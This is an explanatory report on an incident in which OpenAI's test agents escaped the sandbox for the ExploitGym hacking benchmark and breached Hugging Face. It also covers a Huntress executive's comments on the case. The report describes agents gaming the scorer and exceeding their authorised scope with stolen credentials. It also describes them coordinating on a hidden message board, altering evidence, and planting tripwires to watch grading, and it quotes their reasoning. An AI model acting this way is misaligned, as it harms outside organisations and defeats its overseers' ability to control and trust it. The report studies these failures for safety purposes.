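# OpenAI's disclosure of an autonomous AI compromise, and the Huntress chief executive's claim that such threats are now real

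## What OpenAI disclosed and what Huntress's chief executive said

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and the company did not know it was happening. Hugging Face reported an unidentified intruder on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. About three weeks later, the trade publication CRN published an interview in which Kyle Hanslovan, chief executive of the security company Huntress, said the event showed that autonomous hacking was no longer theoretical.

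### The parties and the terms

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains some of the world's most capable AI models and tests them before release, partly to learn what harm they could do if misused. Hugging Face runs a site where developers publish and download models and the data used to train and test them.

Huntress sells security monitoring to small and medium-sized businesses, and says it now protects more than 285,000 businesses. Huntress (2023) dates the company's founding to 2015, after Hanslovan had spent ten years supporting offensive cyber operations. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, describes its product as automated detection backed by human analysts around the clock. Huntress also works with managed service providers (MSPs), firms that run IT, and often security, for smaller businesses. It therefore has a commercial interest in how these businesses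 and MSPs respond to AI threats. CRN, a brand of The Channel Company, writes for the same audience. "The channel" is the trade's name for companies that resell, install and run other makers' technology.

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. An autonomous compromise is a break-in in which an AI system chooses and carries out the steps without a person directing them. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An automated program called the scorer determines whether an agent has passed. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate what runs inside it from other systems and the internet. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, according to *Brief independent investigation of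 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased prototype, here called the internal research model, which METR and Redwood call HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that ran in this test with its cyber safeguards reduced.

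The sandbox had one deliberate opening, an internal package repository from which agents could fetch software. The repository ran JFrog's Artifactory. The agents improvised an unauthorised message board inside it, where they left one another notes. They also got through the repository to the internet by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about when it is first used. There they found credentials (passwords, tokens or keys that give access to an account or system) and used them to get into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve real users. Much of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while it works.

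Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In this case, the AI tried to earn a good score by going through another company's servers.

### The public record, July and August 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the incident. It reported an intrusion into part of the company's production systems "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. The underlying model might have been a commercial one with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker being able to enforce limits on use. The intruder had accessed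 a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face had found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

The public still knew no more than that on 20 July, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. CRN's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later wrote that the agent's sophistication had already made his company suspect a leading AI developer.

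OpenAI had read the notice as a customer. According to its technical report of 26 August, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert drew its attention to unusual activity in its own research systems. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the intruder.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that a combination of its models, tested with reduced safeguards, had caused what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". It described its findings as preliminary. Delangue praised OpenAI's cooperation and said in his post that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* noted that a day earlier the company had described a separate case, in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and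 posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenAI and Hugging Face released details gradually. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions the day before. Hugging Face gave the dates in a technical timeline on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a part of the timeline that covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI amended its post on 28 July, and again on 29 July to name the outside organisations it had brought in. CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping OpenAI check its understanding of what the models had done on the affected networks, while METR and Redwood Research were to assess the models' behaviour.

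OpenAI gave its first long account in a talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The speakers were Eric Wallace, who leads an alignment team at the company, and Michael Dalton, who works on its infrastructure security. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that a video went online the following night and spread quickly. CRN published the Hanslovan interview on 10 August. On 26 August, OpenAI released its summary and a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood released their own 91-page analysis the same day, which covers mostly the period from 7 to 13 July.

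Hanslovan was therefore discussing the disclosure OpenAI made in July, nearly three weeks before the interview appeared. The August documents add details to what OpenAI had already admitted.

### What the later accounts changed

The best-known correction concerns the stronger of the two models, which OpenAI called "an even more capable pre-release model" on 21 July. Readers could easily take that to mean a product close to launch. The 28 July update said that the model was an internal-only research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, and that the company had since deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. The technical report added that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

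OpenAI also took time to confirm how many models were involved. Its first post described a combination of models "including" two, and Brockman stressed to Fortune that the company had not said there were only two, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The August report confirmed that two models took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. A third, also internal and not for release, took part in a separate episode on 19 July, when agents gained high-level access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

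At first, Hugging Face was the only outside victim OpenAI mentioned. A week later, OpenAI reported that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI also identified the "third-party software" in its first post as Artifactory. The agents had used a program on Modal, a cloud computing company, as a staging point. On 29 July, Hugging Face amended its account to clarify that the agents had got in through a program run by one of Modal's customers and that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised.

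The Black Hat talk moved the start of the events back two months, to May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in the package repository. In early July they overloaded the repository and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI investigated, patched a flaw, cleared the agents' message board and believed it had solved the problem. Two days later the agents had a new board. The July posts mentioned none of this and presented the break-in as the work of models fixed on solving a single test.

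Two further revisions came on 26 August. OpenAI had written in July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate but incomplete, because the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face made it public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed the delay among the report's main findings.

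The account of the agents' motive also changed. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers within hours of finding one another, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. In a summary published the same day as those findings, OpenAI still named looking up solutions online as a primary motive. But it also described agents that continued the attack for days after they had the right answer, because they expected the scorer to check how they had got it.

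### What Hanslovan said

Hanslovan spoke to Kyle Alspach, the CRN editor who had covered OpenAI's admission in July, for the video series *Security or Else!* The written version, CRN's *Huntress CEO*, also touches on the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers, cooperation between security vendors and law enforcement, and Huntress passing $250 million in annual recurring revenue.

CRN doesn't date the recording, but says that several more autonomous hacking incidents became public in the days after it, some involving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and others involving OpenAI models. Two disclosures help to date the recording. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model under test had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. On 4 August, the UK AI Security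 Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet during one of its own tests, a case that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later summarised. Hanslovan therefore spoke after 21 July, probably before the end of the month and almost certainly before the Black Hat talk. He could have read OpenAI's admission and perhaps Hugging Face's timeline, but OpenAI had not yet disclosed the message board, the months of earlier activity or the attempts to fool the scorer.

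His remarks contain four claims, which call for different kinds of evidence.

One of Hanslovan's claims is that autonomous hacking is real. He said "This is real" and that the event had "crossed the threshold" into something "very much not theory anymore". The claim is about what has already happened, and others close to the incident also made it. Hugging Face had written in its notice of 16 July that autonomous offensive tools were "no longer theoretical". At Black Hat, Dalton said that fully automated attacks "are real now", according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned 'collective attacks' via secret 'message board'* (2026).

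Hanslovan also said that security working at human speed cannot keep up. In CRN's paraphrase, autonomous attackers will move quickly across computers and between customers' systems, and will overwhelm teams that investigate by hand or rely on disconnected products. Taken alone, his statement that "There's no way a human's going to keep up with it" rules out people altogether, but he was speaking of teams that "can't leverage AI-native workflows", which leaves room for people who work with AI tools. That narrower claim fits the company he runs, whose service combines automation with human analysts.

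CRN paraphrases him as arguing that the rise of autonomous attacks makes managed service providers more important rather than less, because they have security expertise and can see across many customers at once. This claim about who can best defend small businesses would need its own support even if everything he said about the attackers were true.

The last claim, quoted in CRN's headline, is about who is exposed and who has to act: "we've all been drafted—whether we like it or not". CRN does not specify who "we" includes, but the interview is addressed to managed service providers, and "drafted" implies people who did not volunteer. On that reading, a small firm that has never used an AI agent would still have to defend itself against such agents, or pay someone else to do it.

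## The test, its isolation, and why the models tried to cheat

Each of OpenAI's agents had to attack one piece of software inside a closed environment, using one known flaw and no other. The task had nothing to do with Hugging Face, but hundreds of the agents ended up attacking the company. How widely Hanslovan's warning applies beyond this case depends partly on why they did so.

### What ExploitGym asks

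Many software flaws only crash a program. Others let an outsider read or change a little of the program's memory, and a skilled attacker can sometimes build on that until the program runs the attacker's own commands. Security researchers call the result an exploit. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how well AI agents can turn flaws into exploits. Most of the group are academic researchers, but it also includes staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among them Eric Wallace, who later presented OpenAI's account at Black Hat.

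The benchmark has 898 tasks, all based on real flaws that developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 involve the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must then make the program run code with unauthorized privileges. It proves it has done so by reading a "flag", a secret value it has no legitimate way to access.

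Under the published rules, an agent passes only if it captures the flag by using the intended flaw. A second AI model, the judge, reads the full record of the agent's work to check this, because agents often capture the flag another way. In the benchmark's first trials, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and used the intended flaw for 157. In the other cases, the agent had usually come across a more convenient flaw near the one it was studying. In a few runs, it decided that the given flaw was useless and looked for an entirely different way in.

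The benchmark's designers had therefore seen agents cheat well before July. One of them, Jingxuan He of the University of California, Berkeley, told Bloomberg that the team had assumed models would look for shortcuts. In the interview, which ran in The Star as *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026), he said that earlier cheats "would only operate within the sandbox and the repositories provided". He was surprised in July by the scale, and that the agents went into another company's infrastructure.

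### Safeguards off, network closed

OpenAI normally runs the models it sells with classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous hacking requests. With the classifiers on, a test would measure the filters rather than the models' hacking ability. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped every attempt, 88% of them before the agent had used a tool. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do so that it could decide what protection a release would need. It therefore ran ExploitGym without the classifiers and, according to its July statement, with models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

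That choice made the sandbox more important. Each agent had its own computing environment, which could include a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled the network separately. Some of its research workloads could browse the web through a monitored cache, but OpenAI says the ExploitGym environment gave the models no direct internet access. Agents requested software packages from a repository, which could fetch them from public sources and keep copies. The benchmark's own trials had similarly limited agents to a short list of approved software sources, partly to stop them from looking up answers on the web.

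The July statement described this environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a server that did, and anyone able to misuse that server could use its connection. All the agents also shared the repository. METR and Redwood note that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could see traces of other agents' downloads before any of them had tried to communicate. A single program therefore separated the agents from both the internet and each other. In its August report, OpenAI accepted that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach and exploit shared services.

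Unlike the published test, OpenAI's version had no judge. As METR and Redwood understand it, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, not how the agent had obtained it. This weakens the test as a measurement, because in the published results, counting flags alone would have credited GPT-5.5 with 210 successes instead of 120. It also means that any agent with the right flag would have passed, however it got the flag, though the agents did not know this.

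### The two models

METR and Redwood attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, though they cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. Few OpenAI staff used the internal model. The investigators believe it was neither a "helpful-only" model, meaning one not trained to refuse harmful requests, nor a model built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. They could not run the model themselves, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used the model.

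The 95% figure does not show how much worse the internal model behaved, because OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model. If 95% of the agents in the experiments ran on the internal model, the two models would have joined the attack at the same rate. Sol's share also depends on what is counted. OpenAI gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts that contained traces of the main message board, and 122 of them, about 10%, came from Sol.

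Sol played a small part in the incident. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent reproduced another agent's method and ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and others read protected data. The unusual training of a research prototype therefore doesn't explain the whole incident.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

Some ExploitGym tasks have no solution. Wang and colleagues drew the software flaws from public records, and a flaw that can crash a program may not let an attacker control it. They did not have a working exploit for every task, and they listed this as a limitation because an agent may fail at a task that is impossible.

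After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its results and found 198 tasks that no model had ever answered correctly, despite many attempts. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The table shows what these two percentages imply.

| Tasks | Number | Share of benchmark | Share of tasks discussed | Discussed share divided by benchmark share |
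|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 198 | 22% | 93% | 4.2 |
| Solved at least once | 700 | 78% | 7% | 0.09 |

If the agents had discussed tasks at random, 22% of the tasks on the board would have been ones that no model had solved. The actual share was 4.2 times as high, while tasks that some model had solved appeared at 0.09 times the expected rate. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

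METR and Redwood describe how an agent that cannot succeed by the intended method starts exploring and ends up at the package repository. Because the task concerns a flaw in existing software, an obvious idea is to download another version of that software or find published instructions, and the repository is the only place the agent can look for either. The agent that started the main message board followed roughly this path. It had concluded that its flaw could never reveal the flag, because the program discarded the only data the flaw affected.

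However, an impossible task was not enough to make an agent an intruder. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiments, only about 1,200 took part in the message board between 8 and 13 July. Even if there were only 20,000 agents, spread evenly over the benchmark, some 4,400 would have been given a never-solved task, more than three times the number that joined the board. Agents also spend the longest on never-solved tasks, which are the hardest, so the 47-fold difference combines the effect of impossibility with the effect of working longer.

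The benchmark's authors put the share of impossible tasks above 22%, and METR and Redwood cite them for an estimate of 30% to 40%. That estimate probably comes from an email reported by the blogger abstatisticalconsulting in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. In it, the authors estimated that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable when the target programs' standard defences are off. More tasks would be impossible with the defences on, and OpenAI has not said which setting it used.

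The two estimates probably differ because of the missing judge. If 30 to 40 per cent of the 898 tasks are impossible, that is about 270 to 360 tasks, and OpenAI's models have produced correct answers to at least 70 of them. "Impossible" means that no one can capture the flag with the specified flaw, but an agent can still capture it through a different flaw, and a scorer that checks only the flag will record a correct answer. On that reading, the 198 tasks are those the models did not solve by any route, and more than 198 were impossible as set.

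OpenAI had seen smaller versions of this problem in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. The agent worked on it for a long time, then tried unsuccessfully to make the package repository fetch the files. On 13 May, another agent, which did have web access, could not find a file it needed. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and tried to get the file with someone else's access token, which was exposed on the public internet.

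### Persistence

An agent with an impossible task can also give up. In the benchmark's first trials, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their runs early after judging that the flaw was unusable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, out of the two hours available. It solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for its predecessor, which suggests that it gave up on some usable flaws. ExploitGym gives no credit for correctly reporting that a task cannot be done, so giving up never improves a model's score.

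OpenAI had trained its internal research model to persist, and it reports that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. The longer they worked, the more often they turned to methods outside the rules. Agents were generally more likely to take part in the message board and the attack when their tasks were harder and when they were allowed more reasoning tokens, the units of text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI varied this allowance, and for some agents set it far above what its customers can buy. Some agents ran for days.

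The long runs made sense. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two, it kept finding new exploits with no clear sign of levelling off, so a short test would have understated what it could do. But a longer run also gives an agent more time to explore its environment.

OpenAI treats the link between effort and participation as evidence that persistence can amplify misbehaviour. Exposure may explain some of the link, because an agent that runs for three days has more chances to come across a message board than one that runs for three hours, even if both are equally willing to break rules. Separating the two effects would require comparing agents' behaviour after equal time, or after they had all seen the board. Either way, the finding supports supervising long runs on hard tasks more closely than short ones.

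### What training had rewarded

Persistence and a hopeless task don't fully explain why these agents turned to the systems around the task. They could have spent their days trying ever stranger ways to use the given flaw. Their training helps explain why they didn't.

Models of this kind learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. The grader usually checks only the outcome, so training strengthens a method that works whether or not it breaks the rules. After the incident, OpenAI searched the chain of thought from past training runs and found cases where training had strengthened rule-breaking methods.

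In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent noticed a weakness that let it write files where the original was stored, used it to reach the program, and submitted an exact copy. The grader gave it a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site so that the page showed a particular update time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser ran with full administrative rights. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time directly, and was also rewarded.

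The second case looks much like the July incident on a small scale. The agent could not do the task with the tools provided, so it took over the system they ran on. OpenAI says such probing was most common when an expected tool or internet access was missing or broken, and became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the internal research model. Cheating in general rose over the runs that contributed to the incident. In rare cases OpenAI had also rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The internal model had trained during the weeks when a message board and a route to the internet were available through the package repository, so it may already have practised some of what it did in July.

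OpenAI gives two reasons why it did not prevent this. First, at the scale of its training runs, infrastructure faults make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Second, users often want a capable agent to find unexpected shortcuts, so it is hard to say in advance which ones to punish. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen.

The evidence on training comes only from OpenAI, because the agreed scope of METR and Redwood's investigation excluded how the behaviour arose. This evidence counts against OpenAI's own methods, so it is more believable than a finding that cleared them. Still, a rise in the behaviour during training does not prove that these rewards caused the attack, because a more capable model will find more weaknesses in its surroundings whatever its inclinations. Training a comparable model without the faulty rewards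 and giving it the same impossible tasks would test whether they did.

OpenAI's August report calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal. The individual parts were not rare, though the combination may have been. OpenAI researchers had co-written the paper that warned of impossible tasks and recorded agents leaving the intended path. OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and its own later count showed that cheating and probing had been growing for some time. The surprise was genuine to the extent that nobody had yet seen agents go from cheating and probing into another company's servers.

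### Answers, or a way past the scorer

OpenAI said in July that the agents mainly wanted the test's solutions, while METR and Redwood concluded that they mainly wanted a way past the scorer. Which account is right depends largely on the order of events, which the investigators pieced together from the agents' messages and chains of thought.

Late on 8 July, within an hour of the main message board's founding, an agent suggested that the benchmark generated its flags by a predictable rule, which would let anyone who knew it work out the flag for any task. Another agent then captured its flag from the target program and confirmed that the predicted value matched. By the morning of 9 July, the agents on the board had a general method for producing correct answers. They found working Hugging Face credentials only about a day later, and first got data out of the company's servers on 11 July.

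The agents could have submitted these answers and passed, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the published benchmark's judge, and wrongly concluded that a judge would also read their transcripts in this version and fail them if the flag had come from anywhere but the intended flaw. They even treated an agent that had seen its computed flag as "poisoned", because the flag now appeared in its transcript with no legitimate source, and they warned newcomers not to look.

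From then on, much of the agents' work on the board focused on the judge they imagined. They looked for ways to fake a convincing capture of the flag, alter the records of their own actions, or interfere with the grading. They targeted Hugging Face because it might store other people's ExploitGym runs, and with them clues about how the scorer worked.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. Forty-four were exploring opportunistically, and 21 aimed to help other agents. The classifier also assigned each agent one main motive, which was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

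METR and Redwood did not check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two leading motives are hard to tell apart, because a record of someone else's successful run can show both how to solve a task and what the scorer accepts. Many agents had no clear plan. One that became a coordinator of the attack noted that a search of similar material had already turned up nothing, but continued in case other records might contain something new. The percentages also describe agents that joined at the peak, when the attack was already under way, so they are weaker evidence of why it began. The search for credentials seems to have started with the agent that founded the message board, after it noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a similar benchmark.

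OpenAI kept to its explanation in August, but its technical report also describes the agents' attempts to erase or alter evidence so that the evaluator would not notice their cheating. The two accounts therefore overlap, and the dispute is mostly about which motive came first. The timing gives METR and Redwood the better case on that point, because an agent that already has the answer, or is confident that its task has no solution, has little reason to steal an answer key.

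The difference affects what would prevent a repeat. If the agents had been after only the answers, keeping solutions out of reach and removing impossible tasks might have been enough. Agents that are trying to get past the scorer will treat any check on their honesty as another obstacle. Here, believing that a check existed did not lead the agents back to the assigned method. Most of those on the board worked on defeating the check instead, partly because the assigned method could not work.

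### What the agents wrote about the rules

According to METR and Redwood, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used another. The benchmark's own prompt, which abstatisticalconsulting published in part, also rules out triggering the flaw and then succeeding by unrelated means. It is therefore hard to argue that the agents were merely following an aggressive instruction too literally.

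METR and Redwood searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and found strong evidence that they often did. They found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the job. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its scope, then gave its reasons for carrying on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

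A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept using stolen credentials. While the break-in was under way, a third asked on the message board whether it could email the researcher who owned a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had asked obeyed. These agents could apparently recognise an ethical limit and sometimes act on it.

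A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, others that they saw no way to do it. When agents reasoned about hiding their actions, they were nearly always thinking of an automated scorer or security check. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

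All of this rests on what the models wrote while working, which may be an incomplete record of what drove their behaviour. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look better than they were. But agents that wrote that they were out of bounds did have that information, and most of those in the attack behaved much the same anyway. More explicit instructions alone would therefore probably not have helped much.

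### The same test under production settings

OpenAI's main reassurance to customers is that the models they use run under different conditions. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It then compared the sparse, general instructions it uses for research models with the system prompt and harness of its commercial products. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions a model receives before the user's request, and a harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, the commercial setup could reduce these compromises more than 100-fold.

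OpenAI also ran records from the incident through its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The classifiers that OpenAI had switched off would have treated the ExploitGym work itself as too dangerous to continue.

The 100-fold figure is encouraging, but somewhat puzzling given how readily the agents broke the rules they already had. The broader wording of the production prompt may matter, since it tells a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions in general, while the ExploitGym instructions concerned one flaw in one program. The harness may matter too, and because OpenAI changed both together, the result does not show which caused the change. The report is also inconsistent about which product's settings were used, naming ChatGPT's in one place and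 those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, the number of runs or a breakdown by model. Drops from 50% to 0.5% and from 1% to 0.01% are both 100-fold, but they would have very different consequences for a company running millions of agents. OpenAI also says the rate "can" fall this far, without saying how often it does. Nor does it say whether the new evaluation reproduced the conditions of July, when agents ran for days and could find a message board full of others already breaking the rules. Those conditions matter because hundreds of agents could use what one discovered. One per cent of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face would be seven, and it took only one to find working credentials and share them.

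The comparison also concerns customers, whereas the incident happened in a research environment where OpenAI had deliberately removed the production safeguards. OpenAI will need to remove at least some of them again whenever it wants to measure a model's full capability. During those tests, protection has to come from the sandbox, the new training and monitoring OpenAI has promised, or a model that stays within bounds without a reminder, and the production result does not test any of these.

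## How agents that were meant to be separate worked together

OpenAI trains its leading models to work in teams. A model can use a tool the company provides to start a few helper agents, divide a task among them and exchange messages with them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not using this tool. OpenAI meant them to work alone, on separate tasks in separate sandboxes. They found one another through the package repository, a shared service where each could leave traces that others could read.

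### From a missing file to a message board

The first known message dates from 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not get. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the repository asking for it, though it wrote in its chain of thought that this was unlikely to work. The file may have been missing by accident. At Black Hat, Wallace described a task for which his team "accidentally forgot to upload the file", SC Media reported.

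By the next day, other agents had found notes like this one and were adding their own. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the repository that also let them write there, so they did not have to exploit a flaw. Agents running on different models and taking different tests could all read the notes. They soon shared more than requests for help. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the repository to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board, and by early July they were passing one another commands, results and credentials.

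After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which wiped the board. OpenAI calls this a side effect of the repair, since its responders did not yet know how much the agents were communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on the afternoon of 8 July agents were leaving messages again by a different method. They still shared the rebuilt repository and could write to it. Deleting the messages also could not undo anything the internal research model had learned from using the old board in training.

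At about 11 p.m. UTC that day, an agent that did not know about the new board started another board, which became the main one. It was stuck on an impossible task, had noticed other agents' downloads, and asked those agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. According to METR and Redwood, the agent that started the board did not fully understand that it had inspired the others. It wrote that many agents had "simultaneously discovered messaging".

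Agents may rarely think of starting a board, but in a large test only one has to, and the others only need to answer. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of thinking to leave a message, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents would do so is 86%.

Later experiments support this distinction between starting communication and answering it. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) describes tests of four OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in which agents had a shared folder but no messaging tool. No agent tried to communicate when the folder was empty, but some replied and began exchanging files after the researchers added a short greeting from an invented agent. Agents were more likely to communicate when they had little chance to learn on their own and when they shared a task, as many of OpenAI's agents did in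 July. A safety test with only a few agents and an empty folder could therefore miss this behaviour.

Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, a term they first used for termites, which build nests by responding to traces of one another's work. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) applies the term to the July incident and reports that AI agents can coordinate through shared storage even when nobody has told them that other agents use it. Removing messaging tools is therefore not enough to isolate agents that can write to storage other agents can read.

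### How many took part

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR and Redwood, about 1,200 of them used the main board, and these had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, or nearly 60 per agent. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that fits its description, 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

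The investigators sorted most of the board's traffic by type. About half was replies, information and ideas, and a quarter was questions and requests. Only about 5% was explicit coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to stop.

### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent introduced itself there. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, so it could work longer before its run ended. The founder decided to pass on its research and posted a file of its findings and current projects. The new agent took over the effort to fool the scorer.

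The successor soon began to delegate, sending hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often gave parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor. By METR and Redwood's rough estimate, the successor sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, by which time other coordinators had become more active. Nothing in the test gave it authority over the others, so an assignment had an effect only if another agent accepted it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* therefore overstates how much one agent controlled when it calls the result "a sprawling hierarchy".

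Agents also developed rules to avoid interfering with one another. An agent could claim a shared resource, ask others to leave it alone, or veto a proposed step. In one team, a file that only its owner was supposed to change disappeared while the owner was silent. A teammate with a copy checked how long the team had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Another agent followed the same rule but defeated its purpose by giving the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead.

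The agents picked up new practices by copying one another. The first agent to create a personal mailbox on the board never received a message there. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

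Conflicts between agents continued throughout. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another was blocking a shared queue with its programs and had ignored requests to pause.

### Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk

The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working, so no agent could observe how its own answer was scored. On 9 July, one agent suggested that the group could find out if an agent about to finish left behind a "tripwire", a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. A faulty tripwire could make the agent that set it fail its task, and a working one would report too late to help that agent.

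Several agents that were nearly out of budget tried this within hours. Some triggered their own tripwires by mistake and apologised to the board, but a few sent back real information. The agent that had suggested the idea later prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission. It then decided that what the others would learn didn't justify the risk to its task, and removed the tripwire minutes before submitting.

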